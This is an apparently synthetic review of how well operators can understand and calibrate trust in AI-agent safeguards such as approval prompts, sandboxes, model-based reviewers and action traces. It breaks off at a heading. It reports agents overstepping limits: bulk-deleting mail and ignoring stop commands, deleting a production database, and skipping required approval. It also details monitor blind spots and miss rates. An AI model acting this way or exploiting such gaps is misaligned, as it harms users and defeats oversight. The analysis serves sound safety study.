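# Legibility of AI safeguards to the people responsible for them

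## What it means to understand a safeguard and to trust it the right amount

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as reading files, running commands and sending messages, to reach a goal set by a person. These actions affect real accounts, so people add safeguards, which are mechanisms meant to stop, limit or reveal harmful actions. Some safeguards are short written rules that anyone can read, while others are AI models whose decisions nobody can work out in advance. A safeguard's legibility is how well the people responsible for it can inspect it and foresee what it will do. The practical question is whether legibility helps them judge how strong the safeguard is. Most of the concepts used here come from several decades of research on how pilots, plant operators and other workers deal with automation.

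In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, set an agent called OpenClaw to work on an email inbox. The safeguard was an instruction, quoted by Willison (2026), that asked for suggestions about what to archive or delete and ended "don't action until I tell you to." *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that this had worked for weeks on a test inbox. The real inbox was far larger and triggered compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier part of a session to fit the model's limited working memory. The instruction was lost in compaction, and the agent began deleting old mail in bulk. Yue repeatedly ordered it to stop from a phone, but this had no effect, and Yue had to run to the computer.

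Before leaving the agent to work on the real inbox, Yue had to decide how much to rely on a one-sentence rule. The evidence looked good, since the rule was clearly worded and the agent had followed it so far. But Yue could not tell from this evidence that the rule would stay in effect only for some inbox sizes.

Yue was the agent's operator, meaning someone who configures, supervises or answers for an automated system. At home, one person does all of this. In a company, the work is usually divided among a user who gives the agent its task, an administrator who sets its permissions, and a manager who is accountable if it wipes a customer's records. Each of them sees different things, and the manager may only ever see a policy document.

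### Legibility as successful prediction

A safeguard is legible to an operator who can inspect it and then correctly predict what it will and will not stop, and opaque to one who cannot. To measure this, a tester can show the operator the safeguard and a list of twenty actions, ask which ones it will block, then try all twenty and count the correct answers. The score depends on the person as well as the safeguard, since a network rule can be legible to the administrator who wrote it and opaque to the manager who approved it. Yue would probably have scored well on the small inbox, but a score holds only for the conditions of the test.

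Simple safeguards are often easier to predict, but not always. "Block the delete command" is a simple rule, but an operator may not foresee that an agent can still destroy a file by overwriting it with an empty one. A list of two hundred websites that an agent may contact is tedious to read, but anyone can look up whether a given site is on it.

Visibility is not enough either. Yue's chat window displayed the agent's commands as they ran, but nothing in it indicated what would make the agent stop. By contrast, *Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018) describes an automated system on British railways that sets routes for trains without showing which route it will set next. Signallers use their experience and knowledge of the system to decide when to step in. The paper therefore treats understandability (grasping what the automation is doing, how and why) and predictability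 as separate dimensions of trust. Prediction from experience alone falls short of legibility, and, as the inbox case showed, a track record covers only the conditions in which it accumulated.

Making a safeguard legible also differs from explaining the AI model behind the agent. Explainable AI (XAI) research tries to show why a model produced a particular output. An operator does not need such an explanation to know that an agent confined to a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, with no network connection cannot email a customer list. The distinction does not hold when the safeguard is itself a model or only an instruction to one. Yue's rule was an instruction that nothing outside the model enforced, so predicting whether it would work required predicting how the model would behave.

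A rule's text can be easy to read while its effect remains unclear. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that a coding agent deleted a company's production database despite written instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly requested them. An operator could have learned from those instructions what the company wanted, but not what the agent was unable to do.

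People can also feel in control of a system without understanding it. Before the incident, Yue had removed every line Yue could find in the agent's instruction files that told it to be proactive. Afterwards, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue wondered whether one had been missed: "that's the part I haven't figured out yet." Asking people whether they understand a system therefore does not establish that they do. In *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, Rehman (2026) surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea about their understanding of a system of their choice, and warns that such answers do not measure demonstrated comprehension and that users may overestimate how much they understand.

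### Trust, reliance and their failures

*Trust in automation*, a review by Lee and See (2004), gives the standard definitions of trust and reliance. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine acting on someone's behalf will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving an action unchecked. An operator's trust in a safeguard is the expectation that it will do its job, and their reliance is what they do based on that expectation.

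Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance because other factors affect whether trust leads to reliance. Beliefs about a system shape trust, which is an attitude. That attitude shapes an intention, which becomes an action only if workload, time and effort permit. An administrator may distrust an automated reviewer and still leave it in sole charge on a Friday evening because nobody else is available, so it would be wrong to infer trust from that decision.

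Calibration is how closely trust matches what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short is distrust. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. It is poor when large differences in performance produce only small differences in trust. Lee and See add specificity, which concerns whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment, or only to the system as a whole. Yue's trust lacked specificity because it carried over unchanged from a small inbox to a large one.

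Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguish between misuse and disuse of automation. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead to failures of monitoring and to biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, which they say is often caused by false alarms. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene while a faulty navigation system let the ship drift for 24 hours before it ran aground, and some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. With an AI agent, misuse might be letting it send files unsupervised because a filter is supposed to catch the confidential ones. Switching off a working filter because it also blocks harmless files would be disuse.

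Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output, or to assume nothing is wrong when it raises no alert, instead of weighing the other available evidence. Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to a repeated signal, as when someone approves the fiftieth permission request of the day without reading it.

### Why a correct average can mislead

Suppose a safeguard catches 95% of an agent's dangerous deletions and 60% of its dangerous data sharing, and that the two are equally common. Its overall catch rate is 77.5%. Of 200 dangerous actions, 100 of each kind, it misses 5 deletions and 40 cases of data sharing. Three imaginary operators, Ann, Ben and Cara, hold different beliefs about the safeguard.

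| Operator | Believed catch rate, deletions | Believed catch rate, data sharing | Misses expected in 200 | Actual misses | Error in belief, deletions | Error in belief, data sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 77.5% | 77.5% | 45 | 45 | −17.5 points | +17.5 points |
| Ben | 95% | 60% | 45 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Cara | 99% | 99% | 2 | 45 | +4 points | +39 points |

Cara trusts the safeguard too much, and far too much for data sharing. Ann and Ben both predict the total number of misses exactly, so a researcher who asked only for an overall estimate would score them as equally well calibrated. But Ann's trust has no resolution, meaning that it doesn't distinguish the kinds of cases the safeguard handles well from those it handles badly.

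The difference matters when they have to act. Suppose each has time to review every action of one kind by hand, and that this review catches every dangerous action. Ben reviews data sharing, and 5 dangerous actions get through. Ann has no reason to prefer either kind, and if she picks deletions, 40 get through. Cara probably sees no point in reviewing anything, so 45 get through.

Suppose company policy lets an action run without review when the operator thinks the safeguard catches at least 75%. Ann, whose average is exactly right, waives review for both deletions and data sharing, and so does Cara. If the company raises the threshold to 90%, Ann reviews both and spends much of her time on deletions, which the safeguard handles well. Ben reviews only data sharing under either policy.

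The accuracy of Ann's average also depends on the mix of work. If data sharing comes to make up nine in ten of the dangerous actions, the overall catch rate falls to 63.5%, even though the safeguard itself hasn't changed. Ann then overtrusts it by 14 points, while Ben's beliefs remain correct.

Some experimental evidence supports the worry that people's trust doesn't reflect differences of this sort. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* compared versions of an automated target recognition system that had the same overall reliability but differed in how often they raised false alarms. Participants trusted the versions about equally, even though the expected errors differed in kind.

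How much harm a safeguard stops is a separate question from whether people know how much it stops, and a study can address one without the other. The three operators have the same safeguard, and without human review it stops 155 of the 200 dangerous actions for each of them. Ben's better knowledge prevents harm only through what he does with it. A safeguard that caught 99% of dangerous actions would stop far more on its own, even if its operator thought it caught only 80%.

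### How studies measure trust

In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) found thirty measures in use. The most frequent was a questionnaire the researchers had written themselves, often with a single item such as "how much do you trust this system?" Questionnaires are easy to run, and they do measure the attitude itself. But a rating of 5 out of 7 can't be compared with a catch rate of 60%, so it cannot show overtrust.

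Behavioural measures record what people do: how often they agree with the system, delegate to it, intervene, or verify its work. Agreement with wrong advice is especially informative, because it counts occasions on which reliance was a mistake. A finer version tracks how far people move towards advice. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, had 89 participants estimate the proportions of two colours in a display, see a machine's recommendation, and answer again. With a first answer *A*, a recommendation *R* and a second answer *B*, the weight given to the advice is

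(*B* − *A*) / (*R* − *A*).

Someone who moves from 40 to 50 after a recommendation of 60 has a weight of 0.5. Love and colleagues also review earlier experiments in which reported trust and behaviour did not match. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out that two people can also make the same decision to rely on a system while thinking quite differently of it.

Another approach counts the errors people catch. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of how people respond to a model's written reasoning, measured error detection, agreement with the model's verdict, and self-reported trust, on the view that each captures a different aspect of the response. Error detection is the most practical of these for safeguards, because the damage comes from missed errors. But it also depends on skill and attention, and a person may catch few errors while knowing that they catch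 few.

None of these measures calibration unless it is compared with the system's real performance, and even the studies that attempt this mostly do it indirectly. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveyed 96 papers, none of them field studies, excluding those that only tried to raise or lower trust. The most common method was to check whether people trusted a reliable system more than an unreliable one. As Wischnewski and colleagues note, this is only a relative measure. People who rated a 90% reliable system at 99% and a 60% reliable one at 95% would pass, even though they overtrusted both. Correlations between trust and reliability have much the same problem. Eighteen papers compared people's reliance with an ideal amount, which comes closer to measuring calibration, although participants may delegate too much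 simply to save effort.

Checking whether people's trust is well calibrated requires independent evidence of how the system performs. Rehman's survey instead asked people to judge their own calibration, and Rehman acknowledges that their answers may differ from their actual calibration.

A direct measure puts trust and performance on one scale and subtracts. *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a testbed for this purpose, defines the gap at time *t* as

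Δ*ₜ* = *Hₜ* − *Mₜ*,

where *H* is the estimate of the person's trust and *M* the estimate of the machine's trustworthiness. A gap above a chosen threshold counts as overtrust, a gap below the negative of that threshold as undertrust, and anything between as good calibration. With a threshold of 5 points, Cara is well calibrated about deletions and overtrusts on data sharing. Ann comes out as perfectly calibrated if the researcher applies the formula to overall rates, and as wrong about both kinds of action if the researcher applies it to each separately.

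In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) had 418 people in Britain judge 15 AI predictions about skin lesions on scales from 0 to 100, then compared the judgements with several measures of the AI's performance on the same cases. The case-by-case ratings showed effects of the information people had received that a 30-item trust questionnaire did not. Participants rated their understanding of the system at about 5.6 out of 7 both before and after the task, but the study found no evidence that their calibration improved with experience. How well calibrated they appeared also depended on whether the benchmark was accuracy, precision or recall (the share of real cancers that the AI flagged). The same problem arises with safeguards, because an operator can be right about the miss rate, the share of dangerous actions that get through, but wrong about the false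 alarm rate, the share of harmless actions that the safeguard blocks.

Benk and Sokol (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. They argue that calibration requires a known right answer and a stable standard of performance, and that many real decisions have neither. This is a problem for agents, because whether deleting a four-year-old email is dangerous depends on what its owner wanted, and the owner may not have decided. It is less of a problem where an organisation can say in advance which actions it forbids. A researcher can then ask operators to predict what share of each kind of forbidden action a safeguard will stop, plant harmless examples of each kind, and compare the predictions with the results.

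## What operators can inspect in the safeguards on current AI agents

To predict what share of forbidden actions a safeguard will stop, an operator needs information such as its rules, its past behaviour or test results. How much of this information an operator can get depends on the kind of safeguard. Two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, have all five main kinds. Both can read and edit files and run commands on a developer's own computer.

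| Safeguard | What makes the decision | What the operator sees before the action | During | After | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | A person | Which kinds of action trigger a prompt | The proposed command or change | The result | Ordinary code, which holds the action until the person answers |
| Standing rule | The text of the rule | The whole rule | Usually nothing | A refusal, if the rule blocked the action | Ordinary code |
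| Sandbox | Limits in a configuration file | The folders and network addresses within reach | Nothing | An error, if the action hit a limit | The operating system |
| Automated reviewer | A model | Criteria in plain language | At most a status line | A verdict, sometimes with a reason | Ordinary code, acting on the model's verdict |
| Action trace | Nothing, since it only records | Nothing | Steps as they happen | The full record | Not applicable |

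### Instructions and enforced limits

The table omits the safeguard people try first, telling the agent what not to do. Claude Code loads a project file, CLAUDE.md, in which teams write instructions such as "never force push" (a force push overwrites the shared history of a project's code). According to Anthropic, these instructions influence what the agent tries to do, but only permission settings change what the surrounding program allows. The program enforces those settings whatever action the model attempts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) draws the same distinction from the case of Summer Yue's inbox.

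Operators can find it hard to tell from the screen whether a safeguard is an instruction in the conversation or an enforced rule. Claude Code has an auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user. If the user types "don't push until I review", the second model treats that as a reason to block pushes. This is more protection than Yue had, but the model rereads the instruction from the conversation at every check, and Anthropic warns that compaction can remove it. For an action that must never run, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which neither the reviewing model nor the user's later messages can override. At first, the typed instruction and the deny rule would probably block the same push, so an operator who watched only the outcome would have no reason to trust one more than the other.

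### Approval prompts and standing rules

A Claude Code approval prompt displays a short description, such as "Run the test suite", above the exact command. The user can allow the command once, refuse it, or choose "don't ask again", which creates a standing rule. Claude Code offers that last choice only when the prompt can show everything the rule would allow. The operator can predict that the command will wait for an answer, but how much harm the prompt stops depends on the person answering. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts.

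Users cannot always tell from a permission setting whether an agent will wait for approval. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested the permission settings of the Claude chatbot, a separate product from Claude Code. Each permission could be set to "Always allow", "Blocked" or "Needs approval". With "Needs approval" selected for creating email drafts, Claude created a draft without asking. The researchers reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic. They concluded that a model was sometimes deciding whether to ask, without notifying the user. The only way they found to stop this was to cut off the tool entirely.

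Claude Code checks its standing rules in a fixed order (deny, ask, then allow) and stops at the first match, even if a later rule is more specific. If a user denies every command for Amazon's cloud service and then allows one harmless listing command, the listing command is still blocked. Anyone who knows the order can work this out from the rules alone, but someone who assumes that the narrower rule wins will expect the command to run. A menu lists every rule with the file it came from, which helps when a company administrator's rules combine with a developer's own.

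These rules match the text of a command, though, and Anthropic cautions that a rule blocking one form of a command is not a security boundary around the program the command runs. An operator can therefore know exactly what text a rule will block and still misjudge which effects it will prevent.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits what an action can reach once it runs. By default, Codex on a developer's computer has no network access and can write only to the current project folder and temporary folders, and the operating system enforces both limits. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists commands for checking these limits. One shows which folders are in the workspace, and another runs a command of the operator's choice inside the sandbox, with an option to log what the sandbox refuses. An operator can therefore run a harmless test and see whether the sandbox blocks it.

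Some details still surprise people. In Codex's network rules, an entry for `*.example.com` covers every subdomain but not `example.com` itself. Codex's Linux sandbox may also fail to work inside a container (a packaged environment that isolates a program from the rest of the machine) if the container's settings block features the sandbox needs. A sandbox covers only what runs inside it. Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, but Anthropic notes that it does not cover everything in a session. A sandbox also does not distinguish good actions from bad ones within its limits, so it can keep an agent from uploading a project but still let it ruin the project's files.

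### Claude Code's auto mode, step by step

Anthropic introduced auto mode as a middle path between constant prompts and no checks at all, and in August 2026 began making it the default. An action goes through these steps:

1. The program applies the user's deny, ask and allow rules. When auto mode starts, it sets aside allow rules broad enough to let the agent run any code it likes. A fixed allowlist also lets through tools that cannot change anything, such as file search.
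2. Most edits to files inside the project folder go ahead without review, because version control (a record of earlier versions) lets the developer inspect them later.
3. Nearly everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe. Its first stage gives a bare yes or no and has orders to err on the side of blocking.
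4. If the first stage flags the action, a second stage reconsiders the same material, this time reasoning in writing, and its answer is final.
5. A blocked action goes back to the agent, which can look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the program returns to asking the person.

As described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. The program removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, which might contain planted instructions. A separate probe scans that content and adds a warning for the agent if it looks hostile. Current versions also give the classifier the text of CLAUDE.md and, before a command that could discard unsaved work, a report on whether any unsaved work exists.

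The classifier and the operator therefore have different evidence. If an agent proposes to cancel a job that the user never named, an operator who reads the output can tell whether the agent looked the job up or invented it, but the classifier lacks the information to distinguish these cases. Anthropic accepted this limitation to protect the classifier from planted instructions. In a separate comparison, the classifier also did worse on cases of overreach when its input included the stripped material.

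Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| Stage | False alarm rate, 10,000 real actions by staff sessions | Miss rate, 52 real cases of overreach | Miss rate, 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts false alarms on the staff traffic from about 850 to 40, but it lets more than twice as many dangerous actions through. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because it comes from real sessions. It is roughly nine of 52 cases, and if those cases were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. But Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out overreach that nobody noticed.

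The rate also differs threefold between overreach and data leaks. Like Ann in the earlier example, an operator who remembers a single figure for "auto mode" may have a belief that is right on average but wrong for each kind of action.

Anthropic describes 17% as a large improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who reviewed every action carefully. It advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

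Anthropic has since added hard denials for sending data outside, which the user cannot waive in conversation, and rules about where sensitive information may go. It also hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After later changes, the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. These rates are not directly comparable with the 17%, because the attacks were artificial and deliberately malicious, whereas the 52 cases involved an agent trying to help. In a separate study with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands.

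### Readable criteria, unpredictable verdicts

Operators can inspect much of what guides the classifier. One command prints the default criteria, another prints the criteria in force after the operator's changes, and a third has a model point out custom entries that are ambiguous or likely to cause false alarms. The criteria are ordinary sentences, and Anthropic advises writing new ones as if describing the company's systems to a new engineer. Nothing the user types can override a hard denial, but a soft denial doesn't apply if a listed exception covers the action or if the user's message specifically describes what the agent is about to do.

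Suppose a soft denial covers force pushes. Under the documentation, "clean up the repo" does not authorise one, but "force-push this branch" does. If the user types "get my branch onto the server, whatever it takes", a careful reader of the criteria would expect a block, since the message never mentions a force push. But in most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger and then accepted a vague remark, or the approval of an earlier action, as consent. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm. Its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned that ambiguous intent and missing context could let risky actions pass, but neither that warning nor a closer reading of the criteria would have helped an operator predict which vague remarks would get through.

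Operators see little afterwards. In most sessions, a block comes with the name of the matching rule, such as "Data Exfiltration", but no written explanation. An action that the classifier allows simply runs, so a wrong approval looks the same as a correct one until someone notices the damage.

The criteria also change. Anthropic's first description of auto mode listed pushing code directly to a project's main branch among the actions blocked by default, but the current defaults allow it. Users who keep the built-in lists receive such changes with new releases, so an operator who had studied the original list would now be wrong about whether a fairly important action is blocked.

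### Codex's Auto-review

OpenAI's Codex can do anything its sandbox permits without review, and a second agent reviews only requests to go beyond it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox permitted 9,280 of them, and the other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. Codex found a safer alternative to four of the seven refused actions and stopped to ask the user about the other three. An operator who knows the sandbox's limits can tell in advance what the 9,280 actions could reach, and needs to understand the reviewer only for the remaining 7%.

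The reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox. It refused 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach and 99.3% of synthetic attacks that used planted instructions to run outside code or send data out. Across all categories of planted instruction, including deletion and tampering, it refused 90.2%, although the researchers thought most of the extra misses were not serious. They do not report the sizes of these test sets. Because the overreach cases were synthetic, comparing their 9.7% miss rate with Claude Code's 17% does not show which reviewer is better.

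Codex's reviewer works from more evidence than Claude Code's classifier, including tool outputs and the agent's visible messages, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer's policy is public, and companies can replace part of it. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer gives the agent a rationale when it refuses an action, and the program keeps transcripts of the reviews. The Codex app can also display a risk level and an assessment of whether the user authorised the action. An operator can learn more from these than from the name of a rule, but only after the decision. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that Auto-review "sacrifices determinism for expressivity" compared with traditional security.

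Test results can also mislead operators who credit the wrong part of the system. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 scenarios with planted instructions, ten times each. Anthropic reports that with permission checks off, 0.09% of attacks succeeded against recent Claude models on average, compared with 19.03% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol under Auto-review. Auto-review cut its model's failures by about two thirds, but auto mode had almost nothing to stop because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack without it. The test compares whole products, so it doesn't show which reviewer is stronger. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

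### Action traces

An action trace shows an operator what the other safeguards did, though it doesn't block anything itself. Claude Code shows the agent's steps as they happen and often collapses several into one line, such as "Ran 3 shell commands", which the user can expand. A separate tab lists recently blocked actions and their commands.

A trace contains both the commands an agent ran, which ordinary code records, and the agent's own account of why it ran them. Anthropic withholds that account from its classifier because it might be persuasive and wrong, but the person reading the trace still sees it. A trace can also hold important information where few users would look. Michael and Roesner opened the browser's developer console to confirm that the Claude chatbot had skipped its approval step, and found the logged request labeled "approvalRequired: false".

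### Where readability runs out

The same researchers surveyed 21 proposed systems, published between 2024 and 2026, that let individual users set an agent's permissions. They sorted the systems by how the user specifies a policy, how the system turns it into internal rules, and how it enforces them. Users might choose from a menu, write plain language or write code. The system might use their input exactly as given, translate it by a fixed procedure, or have a model interpret it or even guess what the user wants. Ordinary code, a model, or the user answering prompts might then enforce the rules. A policy can be readable when the user specifies it but become unpredictable when the system derives its rules or enforces them.

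Of the 21 proposals, twelve kept the user's effort low, eleven gave policies a formal mathematical basis, and twelve enforced policies deterministically, so that the same action always gets the same answer. None did all three. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT's chat and agent modes. These tended to offer either frequent prompts, which give users control but require constant work, or review by a model, which saves that work but shows users little and gives them little control. Codex had an explicit switch for its reviewer, off by default, but it applied to every tool in a session at once. The researchers found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode. Because all five products were closed, the researchers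 had to infer the internal workings from behaviour, and such products change quickly.

In Yan's system, reliable enforcement of a readable rule depends on a model. The user sets "allow", "ask" or "never" for everyday consequences such as spending money or deleting something, and ordinary code applies the rule. But a model first has to identify which tools delete things, for example. It does this from each tool's name, description and list of inputs, without checking what a particular use of the tool would do.

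Three people labelled 120 tools, and Yan used 20 of them to refine the model's instructions. On the other 100, the model's full set of action labels matched the human labels 69% of the time, and its main label matched 90% of the time. When Yan classified ten difficult tools ten times each, five received different action labels on different runs. The labels for ten clear-cut tools never varied. Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each category of action. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they covered and wrongly stopped 4% of those they did not. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced the share of tools the rules missed from 14% to 11%, but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. It did not catch most errors, because they came from confident classifications.

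Yan chose many of the tools because they were ambiguous or high-stakes, so the error rate on ordinary tools may well be lower. The error rates also don't affect Yan's experiment with users, which relied on fixed labels. Still, a user who writes "never delete anything" can't tell from that rule, easy as it is to understand, which deletion tools it will fail to block.

Yan also tried a more legible method, keyword matching, which counted a tool as deleting things if its name or description contained certain words. Anyone could check the word list and predict the method's answers exactly. Across all 120 tools, keyword matching agreed with the full set of human labels 43.3% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the model.

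## Theoretical reasons for and against expecting understanding to calibrate trust

Yan's keyword matcher was easy to predict and often wrong, while the model was harder to predict and wrong less often. Someone choosing between two such safeguards needs to know how much the ability to predict is worth. The argument for the legible one has three premises:

1. Operators should rely on a safeguard only as far as its real performance justifies.
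2. Dangerous misses are rare and often go unnoticed, so operators learn slowly from experience how well a safeguard performs.
3. Operators who know how a safeguard works can predict where it will fail.

If all three premises are true, operators should judge legible safeguards more accurately than opaque ones. Hardly anyone disputes the premise about reliance, but sensible reliance also depends on how much effort checking takes and how much damage a miss would do. An operator can reasonably leave a weak filter unsupervised if the agent is only sorting holiday photos.

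### Why knowing the mechanism should help

Lee and See divide the information behind trust into performance (what the automation does and has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). For Claude Code's auto mode, the published miss rates concern performance, the blocking criteria concern process, and Anthropic's advice about where not to use the mode concerns purpose. People also infer one kind of information from another. Someone who understands the process can estimate performance in a situation that has never come up, which they could not do from a track record alone.

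Lee and See cite research in which people relied on faulty automation as long as they knew about the fault beforehand. In other studies they review, a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large but constant one. An operator can work around a constant fault, for example by watching for file overwrites if a rule never covers them.

Computer security researchers reached a similar position by thinking about hidden flaws. The first design principle in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) is economy of mechanism, which means keeping the design as small and simple as possible. They argue that normal use won't reveal a mistake that leaves an unwanted way in, because ordinary users don't try improper routes. In their view, someone has to find it by inspecting the software line by line, which works only if the design is small.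 *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* makes the broader claim that a simpler design is easier to test and validate.

Saltzer and Schroeder also point out that when a mechanism permits only what someone has explicitly allowed, a mistake tends to block legitimate work, and users notice quickly. A mistake in a mechanism that permits everything not explicitly forbidden tends to let something through, perhaps without anyone noticing. For the same reason, operators usually find out about a safeguard's false alarms much sooner than about its misses.

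Their last principle, psychological acceptability, is that ordinary users should be able to apply protection correctly as a matter of routine, and that they make fewer mistakes when their mental picture of what they want to protect matches the mechanism. A Claude Code user who expects a narrow allow rule to override a broad deny rule has a mistaken picture, because the deny rule still applies.

These principles support legibility, but not equally for everyone. Economy of mechanism helps an expert who reads the code, but a manager who signs off on the result may still not know what the safeguard stops. Openness can also help attackers. Saltzer and Schroeder favour public designs, partly so that sceptical users can check a system for themselves, but they acknowledge that some specialists would keep designs secret to make attacks harder. An agent that can read its own restrictions may likewise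 find a way round them.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a safeguard misses a share *p* of dangerous actions, and that the outcomes are independent of each other. The chance that it stops all of *n* dangerous actions is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

An operator who has seen no misses can rule out, with 95% confidence, any miss rate that would have made such a record less than 5% likely. The highest rate that remains possible satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound is

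*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand gave the classic discussion of it in 1983, and *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites their warning that seeing no events does not mean there is no risk. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact numbers: 29 clean trials put the rate below 10%, 299 put it below 1%, and 2,995 put it below 0.1%.

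Most agent actions are harmless, so dangerous cases accumulate slowly. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, an operator needs about 300,000 actions to see 300 dangerous ones. At 500 actions a day, that takes 600 days, and the vendor may well have changed the safeguard by then.

Even this assumes that the operator notices every miss. Operators rarely know what fraction of misses they notice, but if it is one in five, a clean record over 300 dangerous actions shows only that *noticed* misses are below 1%, and the true rate could be as high as 5%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take 1,500 dangerous actions, or 1.5 million actions in all.

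A single overall bound also doesn't show how the miss rate differs between kinds of dangerous action. For the same assurance about each of ten equally common kinds, the operator needs 300 of each, which means 3 million actions even if someone notices every miss. *R-BED* notes that the formula also assumes that the trials come from the conditions in which the system will operate. Yue's weeks of success didn't meet this assumption because they came from a small test inbox.

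Experience is more useful for detecting a bad safeguard. With a miss rate of 17%, the figure Anthropic reported for overreach, the chance of seeing no misses falls below 5% after 17 dangerous actions. On the assumptions above, reaching that number takes 17,000 actions in total, or 34 days. An attentive operator can therefore discover quite quickly that a safeguard is this unreliable, provided the misses are visible, whereas ruling out a miss rate as low as 1% takes 600 days.

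### Trust without understanding

Learning from experience how far to trust a safeguard is slow, but that is a reason to prefer legible safeguards only if experience is the only alternative. Testers can plant 300 dangerous cases in a day instead of waiting for them to arise. An operator who knows auto mode's separate miss rates for overreach and data leaks can adjust their trust for each, without knowing how the classifier reaches its verdicts.

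Tests can still be too small to detect rare harmful outputs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that if a model produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts, StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 prompts, will produce a clean result 73.1% of the time. A clean result on the largest of the eight test suites it reviews, which has 2,100 prompts, would put the rate below 0.14%. Seven of the eight are large enough to detect a rate of 1% with 95% probability.

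The harder problem is deciding whether a test result applies to the work at hand. A reviewer tested on deleted files may do worse on cancelled jobs. The operator needs either a separate test on cancelled jobs or enough understanding of the reviewer to see why they might differ from deleted files, so understanding is most valuable for tasks on which nobody has tested the reviewer.

*Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) offers a different objection to the argument for legibility by treating calibration as ordinary learning from experience. In its computational model, a person deciding whether to rely on a system recalls similar occasions, gives more weight to recent and frequent ones, and expects a blend of their outcomes. The model draws on data from a visual search task in which people chose between an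 instant automated hint that was right only 70% of the time and a perfect hint that took five seconds. The model's estimate of the automated hint's reliability was close to the ratings people gave.

But that hint was wrong in 30% of trials, and a person who followed it could soon see that the target was somewhere else. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and a safeguard misses 1% of dangerous actions, it fails once in 100,000 actions. Memories in the model also fade unless reinforced, so a single miss months ago would probably have little effect compared with thousands of uneventful approvals since. If people learn the way the model does, they should calibrate their trust well to frequent, visible errors and poorly to the errors that matter most in a safeguard.

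### Feeling that one understands

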